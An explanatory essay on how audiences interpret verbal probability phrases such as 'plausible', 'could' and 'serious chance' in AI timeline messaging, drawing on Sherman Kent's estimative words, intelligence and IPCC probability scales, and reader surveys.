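# How audiences read verbal probability phrases in AI timeline messaging

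## What a timeline phrase leaves the reader to fill in

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The most discussed level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Many forecasters assign probabilities to dates spread over decades, but readers outside the field often see only a sentence saying, for example, that AGI may come "plausibly within a few years" or that there is "a serious chance this decade". These examples are invented, but the careers charity 80,000 Hours used similar wording in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, writing that AGI could "plausibly" arrive within the next decade.

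Verbal probability phrases are words that express how likely something is. An organisation that wants donations or recruits may use them in good faith and still leave readers thinking AGI is nearer, or more likely to come soon, than the organisation believes. Whether that happens depends on how readers interpret the phrases.

### Word, window, event and speaker

To turn "a serious chance this decade" into a forecast, a reader has to decide how large a serious chance is, when the decade ends, what event is meant, and whose opinion it is. The phrase contains only a probability word and a time window, so the reader has to find the event and the speaker elsewhere in the text, if the writer has named them.

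People disagree about what the probability word means even when using it is part of their job. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered that his colleagues put very different odds on a "serious possibility". He surveyed 23 officers about the stock expressions of intelligence reports, and the numbers they gave varied. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), a cross-language study of how people put probabilities into words, treats his survey as early evidence of a gap between what a communicator means and what an audience understands.

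The time window is less definite than it looks. In December 2026, "this decade" has about three years left if it ends with 2029 and four if it ends with 2030, and some readers may take it to mean the next ten years. "A few years" has no set end date. The chance of AGI arriving within the window grows as the window lengthens, so two readers who agree on what "serious" means can still form different forecasts.

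The reader also has to fill in which event the phrase refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor." The paper describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defined both events by whether machines could do the work better and more cheaply than humans, in every task for the first and every occupation for the second. Some of the 69-year gap may therefore come from how the survey asked its questions, and the paper reports that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. A reader of a fundraising letter gets no definition at all. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought,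 2026) mentions an article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI. A reader who agrees with that article will be confused by "a serious chance this decade."

When a timeline statement uses "we", the people it covers may disagree. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with five authors, told a month-by-month story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. When it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The group also complains in the post that several newspapers later mistook the default output of its forecasting model, which ran on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion.

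### Spread is not shift

The number a writer has in mind, or would give if someone asked, is the *intended probability*. The number a reader takes from the phrase is the *received probability*. With an intended probability *p* and received probabilities *r*₁ to *r*ₙ from *n* readers, two quantities matter:

- *Shift* is the average received probability minus the intended one: (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n* − *p*. An upward shift is an overstatement.
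- *Spread* is how far the readers differ from one another, measured for instance by the standard deviation of *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. The value of *p* plays no part in it.

Suppose a writer uses a phrase to mean 30%, and five readers take it to mean 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30%, so the shift is zero, although only one of them understood the phrase as the writer meant it. Another five readers take it to mean 48%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 52%. They agree almost perfectly, but their readings are all too high, by 20 points on average.

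Much of the evidence that people cite against probability words concerns how widely readers' interpretations vary. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 people what numbers they attached to 29 Dutch expressions set in ordinary situations. The answers varied widely, among statisticians as well as everyone else. This is good reason to distrust the expressions as a way to communicate a number, but not to think that readers overestimate what writers mean, because the study had no writer's number to compare the answers with. A list of readers' numbers cannot show whether a phrase about AGI overstates the writer's view either. If readers take "a serious chance" to mean 40% on average, the phrase overstates the view of a writer who means 15% and understates the view of one who means 60%.

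Variation in readers' interpretations can still cause harm by itself when readers select themselves. If only people who read the phrase as 40% or more apply for a job in AI safety, two of the first five readers above would apply. Their average interpretation would be 45%, well above the intended 30%, even though the audience as a whole did not read the phrase as too high.

### One forecast, several true sentences

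An invented forecast illustrates the other distinctions. At the end of 2026, a writer using one fixed definition of AGI estimates a 10% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2050.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
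| 2031–2034 | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 2035–2050 | 30% | about 2% | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | – | – |

A fundraiser with these beliefs can write that AGI could be here within two years, or that there is almost a one-in-three chance of it by the end of 2030. A columnist with the same beliefs can write that AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, that it is more than twice as likely to miss that date as to meet it, and that there is a one-in-five chance it will not arrive before 2051. Both would be reporting their beliefs accurately. Ord, in the Forethought essay, thinks much of the public quarrel over timelines is like this. People worried about AI stress that the world could change in a few years, and more conservative voices answer that ten to 20 years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true under Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and about a one-in-five chance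 within five years.

A sentence can show both ends. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points of a distribution instead of the median year. In the forum discussion of *Broad timelines*, a reader asked Ord what to tell friends who don't like statistics, and Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That wording would also fit the invented forecast, which gives 20% by the end of 2029 and about 59% by the end of 2039 if the probability is spread evenly within each period.

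A writer who wants to give a single date can choose the median year or the modal year. The *median year* is the one in which the forecaster's probability of arrival reaches 50%, here 2034. The *modal year* is the single most likely year. The four invented points don't determine it exactly, but it is 2029 or 2030 unless the writer's curve has a spike somewhere else, since those years get about 10% each and no other year gets more than about 5%. The mode comes years before the median because much of the probability is spread thinly over later decades, so no single late year stands out. A writer can therefore honestly name 2030 as the most likely year for AGI while believing there is a 70% chance that 2030 will end without it.

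Real forecasts have the same shape. Forethought's essay reproduces Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and some time after 2050.

In conversation, people often don't say whether their timeline is a mode or a median. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that most people who claim a "two-year timeline" mean a median, while some may mean another percentile, or an average over only those futures in which AGI arrives. An average over all futures doesn't work, because any chance that AGI never arrives makes the expected date infinite or undefined.

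*AI 2027* was named for a modal year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings. It said that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". One reader in the *Broad timelines* discussion found the choice of title a bit disingenuous. A co-author of the scenario replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began and that changing a near-final draft would have been a lot of work. The co-author added that naming the mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writer is open about it. By that rule the invented writer may put 2030 in a title. Openness is then nearly all that keeps readers from misunderstanding the year, and it only helps those who read past the title.

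### Three ways to overstate imminence

Suppose the invented writer publishes "a serious chance this decade", meaning 30% by the end of 2030. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 60% by the same date thinks the writer's estimate is higher than it is. Researchers can catch this error by asking readers for a percentage.

A different reader correctly understands the probability as 30% but still plans a career or pictures the future as if AGI will arrive in 2030, because that is the only date given. This expected date is several years too early. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like three to five years, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, but he gives no data for this. Press coverage of *AI 2027* provides some evidence. The AI Futures Project lists articles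 in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied the authors had been confident of 2027. Other articles compared the old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The same comparison would suggest that the invented writer's forecast had slipped by about four years, even if none of the probabilities had changed. These articles are weak evidence about ordinary readers, though, because headline writers have their own reasons to prefer a firm date.

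Urgency is harder to assess. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* opens by calling the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 "high enough to act on", without giving a number. A reader might infer the writer's exact probability and date and still feel more pressure to act than either supports. But a small probability can justify a lot of pressure. In Ord's example, a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year would be irresponsible to carry on as usual. So strong urgency alone does not show that anyone has overstated anything. A fairer test compares the reader's response with what the same reader would do after seeing the writer's probability and account of the stakes. By that test, the 80,000 Hours page is more measured than its opening line, since it also advises readers to prepare for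 AGI not arriving and says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile.

These errors need not be in the same direction. Someone may read "we can't rule out AGI by 2030" as a 10% chance when the writer meant 30%, and later remember 2030 as the predicted date.

### Why the writer's belief is the test

All three errors are mismatches between what a writer believed and what a reader took away, regardless of when AGI arrives. A forecast of 30% by the end of 2030 is compatible with AGI in 2029 and with AGI in 2060. If AGI arrives in 2029, a reader who took the forecast to mean 90% will feel well informed, even though the writer meant 30%.

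The events of 2026 make it easy to confuse whether a forecast was accurate with whether readers understood it as intended. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks back at a March 2025 article that argued for a "significant chance" of AGI by 2030, a claim many critics put down to company hype. Todd now thinks the article expected progress to be too slow. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by that September. This is a strong reply to people who called the forecast inflated, but it doesn't show whether readers took "a significant chance" to mean the number Todd had in mind.

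According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 when *AI 2027* was published to December 2030 in January 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The newspapers that presented 2027 as a confident prediction misreported what the authors believed when they wrote the scenario, even though the year may turn out to be right.

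The probability a writer intends therefore needs a date. A sentence on a website that conveyed Kokotajlo's view exactly in January 2026 would have understated his view by November if left unedited, even if every reader still took the sentence to mean the same probability.

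## Fixed scales for probability words, from Sherman Kent to the IPCC

Writers can make probability words much less ambiguous by publishing a short list of them, with a number beside each, and using no others. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists are both supposed to write this way. The practice goes back to a 1951 misunderstanding that Sherman Kent, a co-founder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

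In March 1951 Kent's office told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

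People usually tell this story to show how vague probability words are. The readers also inferred a lower probability than Kent meant, though perhaps not lower than the 20% that one board member meant. The sentence had no single intended probability, because the board members who approved it meant different ones. The staff of an AI safety organisation may likewise all approve "a serious chance this decade" without knowing that they mean different probabilities by it.

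### Kent's bands and the trouble with "possible"

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, first wrote down 11 phrases and tried to attach odds to each. They gave this up because the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands.

| Kent's term | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87–99% |
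| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2–12% |

The bands don't quite meet. An analyst who thinks an event has a 15% chance has no word for it.

Kent gave "possible" no probability band. He wanted to keep it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. His first rule was never to modify it with an adjective or adverb. He treated "could" and "conceivable" as synonyms, so the rule also excluded "could well" and "barely conceivable". Kent admitted in a footnote that ordinary speakers often use "possible" for a low chance, somewhere below 20%, 30% or 40%. He accepted that usage but objected to "serious possibility" and "great possibility", where an adjective makes a word that suggests low odds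 stand for high ones. He also suspected that writers like these phrases because they can hint at a judgement without committing to it.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the project gave language a bogus precision. He could not answer one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will take away a general impression however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent wrote that he saw the truth in this and deplored it.

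Another of Kent's footnotes describes a problem that anyone with a moderately short AI timeline will recognise. If an analyst thinks something important has a 30% chance of happening, the chart's term for it is "improbable", which will probably sound much more negative than the analyst intends. Kent advised adding a few words. He did this himself in a note for readers, explaining that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four that the thing *would* happen.

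### What officials and officers heard

The same issue of the journal carried a survey by David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. In it, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave each of 41 expressions a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" and "likely" easily met this threshold, but "serious possibility" did not. Answers for that phrase ranged from about 25% to 95%. The most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's most common answer.

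So by 1964 the typical policy officer took "a serious possibility" to mean about what Kent had meant by it, or slightly more. The chairman's low reading in 1951 may have been peculiar to that office or that estimate. Judging by Wark's figures, someone who writes the phrase and means 30% would be read as claiming a much higher probability, though his respondents were officials in the 1960s who read it without context.

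The most common answer for each of "possibly", "might" and "could" was 50%, but again people did not agree. Some of those answers may not be real estimates of 50%, because Wark recorded the midpoint when people marked a range. Anyone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Wark also asked about "next few years". Most people accepted that the phrase could be defined, but they were split between two to three years, two to four and two to five.

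The survey of 23 officers mentioned earlier is smaller but better known. Many accounts credit Kent with it, but intelligence analysts at NATO ran it. They wrote sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the probability phrase, such as "highly likely", "almost certain" or "we believe". The officers, who ranged from squadron leader to lieutenant general, wrote down the percentage they would attach to each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article. They nearly agreed on "better than even" and disagreed widely on most of the other phrases. They knew Kent's scale but evidently weren't using it, as the poets would have predicted. Like the Dutch survey, the test shows only how much readers' interpretations vary. It left out "possible", "could" and "serious possibility", the phrases closest to the language of AI timelines.

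In a case from the same period, an intelligence analyst wrote that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken within a week". Asked how likely that was, the analyst said 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the sentence said 80%. Until then, both had believed that they agreed.

### The scales in use now

Kent never got his chart adopted, but American intelligence now has an official scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, set it out in directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Each range of probabilities has two interchangeable terms, and the directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent, the "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international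 body that assesses climate research for governments, has a third scale.

| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
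| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |

The rows match terms only by their order on each scale, so terms in the same row can cover different probabilities. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The IPCC's terms also overlap, since anything "very likely" is "likely" as well. The IPCC has a few extra terms for finer distinctions, such as "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

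Most of the words used to describe AI timelines appear in none of the three columns, including "plausible", "possible", "could", "may", "serious chance", "significant chance", "good chance" and "can't rule out". "A real possibility" looks like the British "realistic possibility", but only the British phrase has an official meaning, and that meaning has changed. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, reproduces an older scale from the UK's Defence Intelligence on which "realistic possibility" covered 25–50%. A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be a "realistic possibility" on that scale but is "unlikely" on today's yardstick.

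All three current scales call a 30% chance "unlikely", and Kent's would have called it "probably not". A writer who publishes "a serious chance this decade" and means 30% is using a phrase that feels very different from the one a government analyst with the same belief would have to use. That doesn't make the phrase dishonest, and Kent's own footnote explains why someone might avoid "improbable" here. But the difference shows how much freedom writers outside these institutions have in choosing their wording.

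Having a scale doesn't guarantee that people use it. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", but in their ordinary sense. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes similar complaints that IPCC authors applied their framework inconsistently. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use probability language from outside the yardstick should state and explain what it means, a rule that a charity could adopt without adopting the yardstick itself.

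### How readers take the IPCC's words

Because the IPCC publishes definitions of its probability phrases, researchers can compare those definitions with readers' interpretations. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) did so in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71, about 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought the authors intended, then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

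Some volunteers got no help. Others could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked, and the rest saw a numerical range printed in each sentence, which brought their answers closer to the official meanings. Among the 132 people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median answers were these:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% |
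| Likely | Over 66% | 67% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% |

Half of the answers were further from the official meaning than these medians. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Having the table helped only a little. Of the volunteers who had it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that fell within the official range, compared with 3% of those who didn't.

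The misreading was much worse at the bottom of the scale. The median for "very likely" was at least four points too low, but the median for "very unlikely" was at least 23 points too high, and the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. To get enough examples of the low phrases, the researchers rewrote four sentences, three of which became double negatives, such as a claim that it is unlikely that there has *not* been significant warming. A reader who loses track of the "not" will give a high number. However, two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

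The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even though all respondents had either the IPCC's table or numbers in the text.

The official meaning of an IPCC probability word is not necessarily what the IPCC intended by it. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods are not simply its authors' degrees of belief. The 2013 report, for example, said that greenhouse gases had "likely" contributed between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming since 1951. The range came from two studies' 90% confidence intervals, which describe how often a statistical method captures the true value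 over many uses. The IPCC then labelled the range "likely", which it defines as a probability above 66%. Budescu and colleagues therefore measured how far readers' interpretations were from a published definition, not from an intended probability.

### Regression to the middle

Readers tend to interpret probability phrases as numbers closer to 50% than the writer intended, which is called *regression to the middle*. This makes high probabilities sound lower and low ones sound higher, so its effect on how readers interpret an AI timeline depends on whether the writer's intended probability is above or below 50%.

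Nobody in these experiments read a sentence about AGI, so what follows is an inference from climate sentences. The simplest model assumes that a fixed share *k* of the distance from 50% survives the journey from writer to reader. For an intended probability *p* and a received probability *r*, both in percent:

*r* = 50 − *k*(50 − *p*)

The Illinois medians give a rough idea of *k*. Taking "likely" to mean 66–90%, since the IPCC has a stronger term above that, the middle of the band is 78%, or 28 points above even. The median reader was only 17 points above even, so about 61% of the distance survived. The same sum gives about 60% for "unlikely", 81% for "very likely" and 38% for "very unlikely". The average is about 60%. For writers with a probability below one half, the model predicts these readings:

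| Intended | If 80% survives | If 60% survives | If 40% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% |

All of these overstate the intended chance, and the error grows as that chance gets smaller. In the middle column, readers take a writer who means 30% to mean 38%, which is a modest exaggeration. They take a writer who means 10% to mean 26%, which could easily change their plans. For distant dates, readers would underestimate the chance instead. The invented forecaster from the previous section gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2050, which readers would take as 68% on the same assumptions. They would think AGI more likely to arrive very soon than the forecaster does, and also more likely not to arrive by mid-century.

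How far this carries over to AI messaging depends on why readers' estimates drift towards the middle. Readers may be unsure what the writer means and choose a middling number to be safe. If so, the drift should appear with almost any vague phrase, including those about AI. Careless answers may add to the drift, because an answer to a phrase that means 5% has far more room to be too high than too low.

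The other explanation is that the IPCC defined common words more extremely than people use them. Ho and colleagues studied what several hundred Americans meant by the same phrases in daily use. With one of their two methods, the best boundaries put "very likely" at 65% and up, "likely" at 45–65%, "unlikely" at 15–45% and "very unlikely" below 15%. When they checked British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences against these boundaries, over 40% fell inside the right band. Only about a quarter fell inside the IPCC's own bands, even though the readers had the IPCC's table. On this account, much of the regression comes from the definitions, and a fundraiser who uses the words in their everyday sense would see less of it.

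Both explanations probably contribute, so for writers who use everyday words in their everyday senses, the middle column is better treated as a high estimate than a central one. In the model, regression caused by readers' caution can raise a 30% forecast towards 50% but never past it. So if a writer means 30% by "a serious possibility" and readers answer 60% or 70%, as Wark's officials most often did, the phrase must mean something higher to them than to the writer.

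### An official AI forecast, with and without its key

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, uses the yardstick throughout and prints the key above its judgements. The NCSC judges that, if defences lag or stay as they are, there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. In the key, that phrase means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, so the NCSC thinks the outcome slightly less likely than not. Without the key, readers could take the phrase as a polite way of raising a remote worry or as a strong warning.

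The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027, and added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Without the key, the two statements together read almost as a no. The key defines "unlikely" as a 25–35% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the unqualified "will need". Someone raising money for AI security could truthfully report the same judgement as "up to a one-in-three chance of fully automated cyber attacks by 2027". The Illinois volunteers' median for "unlikely" was 33%, so readers without the key might still get the number right. They would more likely miss that a 33% chance of such attacks is alarming, which is Kent's point about "improbable".

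Scale words are harder to interpret when the scale isn't shown with them. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, calls AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If the yardstick applies, the agency sees a 25–35% chance that AI will fundamentally change those goals, which is startling to mention in passing. If "unlikely" has its everyday meaning, the sentence is mildly reassuring, so a reader who knows the yardstick may well be more confused than one who has never heard of it.

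Journalists have no duty to preserve the terms either. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, kept the NCSC's "highly likely" (80–90% on the yardstick) when reporting its November 2026 forecast of AI-powered malware. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) called attacks on UK infrastructure by 2028 only "likely" (55–75%). Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* said the country "could" be hit by then, a word with no number on the yardstick. The most certain wording was in the headline of the NCSC press office's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, which described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word.

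## "Plausible", "possible" and "could"

The official scales don't include "plausible", "possible" or "could", so readers who meet these words in an AI timeline have to rely on ordinary usage. There, "plausible" can describe how probable an event is, or only how coherent a story about it is.

### Two senses of "plausible"

A writer who says "It is plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030" may have a fairly high probability in mind, or may have pictured a route to AGI by 2030 and found nothing obviously wrong with it. Everyday uses of "plausible" vary in the same way. A commuter who calls it plausible that the trains will be late thinks there is a fair chance of it, while a critic who calls a thriller's plot plausible means that nothing in it contradicts what the audience knows about the world, and may have no view on how often such things happen.

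Some people in AI safety use the word in the story sense on purpose. They start from the idea that anyone thinking about the future has a few firm constraints, such as that a widely deployed AGI would have a massive impact, and a collection of scenarios that they can picture and would find about equally unsurprising. Four common words then get these meanings:

- *Plausible*: the event is among the scenarios the person pictures.
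- *Possible*: the event is not among them, but it breaks none of the constraints. (People also use the word for an event that does break a constraint, when they suspect that the constraint is wrong.)
- *Implausible*: the event breaks a constraint.
- *Definitely*: a constraint would break if the event did not happen.

None of these definitions contains a probability. Kent similarly wanted "possible" to describe events whose odds the analyst can't estimate. To get from "plausible" to a number, a person has to allow for mistakes in their own picture of the world, what other informed people think, and how many rival scenarios there are. Someone may call each of ten mutually exclusive futures plausible, but their average probability can't be more than 10%. Each added detail also makes a scenario less probable without necessarily making it feel more surprising, so a month-by-month account of AGI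 arriving in 2028 can seem as plausible as the claim that it will arrive that year.

Readers may not hear the story sense of "plausible" at all. The most relevant experiment comes from scenario planning, a method organisations use to prepare for very different futures. Scenario planners ask for "plausible" rather than "probable" outcomes because they expect the word to broaden people's thinking. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 264 graduates. Participants saw current figures for monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price, with diagrams of what might raise or lower each. They then gave a high and a low value for each at a date some months ahead. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and another "probable" ones.

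For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. So "plausible" led people to give a slightly wider range than "probable" did, but a much narrower one than "surprising" did. For COVID-19 deaths, the difference between "plausible" and "probable" could easily have been due to chance.

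The participants also rated how well 11 statements fitted the word they had worked with. In the "plausible" group, ratings of statements about an outcome being likely correlated with each other, as did ratings of statements about a coherent and compelling story, but the two sets were separate. People can apparently tell the two senses apart, even if they choose much the same values for "plausible" as for "probable".

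Derbyshire and colleagues did not ask for percentages, so their experiment doesn't show what probability people attach to "plausible". Their participants also named values themselves rather than interpreting somebody else's sentence. Still, the result should worry a writer who uses "plausible" in the story sense. If readers hear little difference between "AGI by 2030 is plausible" and "AGI by 2030 is probable", they will read a much stronger claim than the writer made.

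### What 5,174 people made of "could happen"

The evidence on "could" and "might" is much better. In 2026 the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reported the results of an online quiz that more than 5,000 people had taken (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). They first compared pairs of phrases and picked the one that conveyed the higher probability. Then they gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. "Plausible" was not one of the 19.

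Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated statistics for each phrase from the public data, which cover 5,174 people. The table gives a selection, and its last column leaves out the lowest 10% and highest 10% of the answers.

| Phrase | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 20% | 11 | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 40% | 18 | 15–60% |
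| Might happen | 40% | 40% | 18 | 15–60% |
| May happen | 42% | 40% | 17 | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 60% | 21 | 25–80% |
| Probable | 71% | 75% | 12 | 60–85% |
| Likely | 73% | 75% | 10 | 60–85% |

"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers of all 19 phrases, with a standard deviation about twice that of "likely". The average answer was above the phrase's official UK meaning of 40–50%. "Could", "might" and "may" had the next widest spreads. People treated "could happen" and "might happen" as near synonyms, and split almost evenly when asked to choose which was more probable. Changing "could" to "might" to sound more cautious is therefore unlikely to lower the probability that readers infer.

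The quiz shows what probability a writer would need to have in mind for "could" to match the average reader's interpretation, though, like the Dutch survey, it can't show an overstatement by itself. If the average reader hears 40%, "AGI could arrive by the end of 2030" suits someone who thinks the chance is 40%. The invented forecaster from earlier, who puts it at 30%, would sound about 10 points too confident. But "AGI is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2030" would make the same person sound about 11 points too doubtful, so neither wording is clearly more honest. The mismatch is large when the intended probability is small. For example, a writer who says AGI "could" arrive by a date and means 10% would be 30 points below the average answer.

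The sample limits how far anyone should trust these numbers. The respondents chose to take a quiz about probability words. Thimons describes them as highly educated, and over three quarters of those who named a country lived in the UK or the US. Only 160 of the 4,737 who gave an age were under 25, so the quiz provides little evidence about students, whom AI safety organisations try hard to recruit. Kucharski found only very slight differences between British and American answers, and some trend with education. That is mildly reassuring about differences within the sample, but people who would not take such a quiz could still answer differently.

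The respondents also saw the phrases without any context, so they couldn't consider the event being described or how much they trusted the speaker. Many gave rough answers. More than half of all estimates were multiples of ten, and some of the 40s may mean little more than "a bit less than even". On the *CAPphrase* methods page, Kucharski describes removing answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, to exclude probable misreadings such as "highly likely" for "highly unlikely". Thimons's figures include those answers, but with this many respondents, a few misreadings can hardly have moved the averages for "could" and "might".

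### Why people call extreme outcomes possible

A second line of research examines which outcomes speakers call "possible" when they can see how often each one occurs. Speakers have repeatedly chosen an outcome from the far end of the range, a tendency known as the *extremity effect*.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people a bar chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ran from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and the middle value was the most common. The participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". They did the same for weight lost on a diet and for how much a brand of jeans shrank in the wash. In each task, between 73% and 77% chose the largest value on the chart, even though it had occurred only about 5% of the time. When the word was "certain", a similar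 majority chose the smallest value, which was just as rare.

Listeners who haven't seen the chart can misread the sentence. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker would have in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours". The average answer was 53%. Together, these results suggest that a speaker may call something possible because it happened in one case out of 20, and that a listener may take it to be as likely as not.

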